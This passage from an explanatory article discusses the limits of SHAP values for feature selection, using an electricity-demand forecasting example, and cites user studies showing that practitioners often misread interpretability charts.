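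The bound is loose in practice. For a model with 20 predictors whose forecasts span 1,000 megawatts, always forecasting the midpoint gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 on the scaled output. The bound of $400\varepsilon$ improves on this only if the average SHAP value is below about 0.6 megawatts. To guarantee a typical difference of at most 10 megawatts, the average SHAP value would have to be below 0.00025 megawatts. The real difference may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The bound also applies to an average over shuffled days, so the difference on real days could be larger.

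A large score on the shuffled data doesn't mean a predictor is needed, either. In the earlier model $11x_1-10x_2$, where two thermometers always agree, both predictors get large scores, yet a model using only one of them could make the same forecasts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for feature selection and say that better methods exist. Their guarantee is about imitating an existing model without one of its inputs. Removing a data source and refitting the model tests more directly whether the source is worth keeping. Neither SHAP nor refitting identifies causes. Dropping the ice cream orders would ruin the forecasts, while dropping temperature might not make them any worse if the model already has the number of air conditioners running.

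### How people read the output

Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study suggests that many users do not make these distinctions. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 about two interpretability tools, one of them SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Heskes and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people apply general-purpose explanation tools without understanding their limits.

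The later study by Krishna and colleagues, in which participants often preferred KernelSHAP for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, points the same way.

Both studies are about understanding and choosing model explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence on how often people mistake a SHAP value for a causal effect. Heskes and colleagues also left it to future user studies to test whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs. A direct test would be to show forecasters the SHAP chart for the ice cream model and ask what would happen to electricity demand if the orders stopped.
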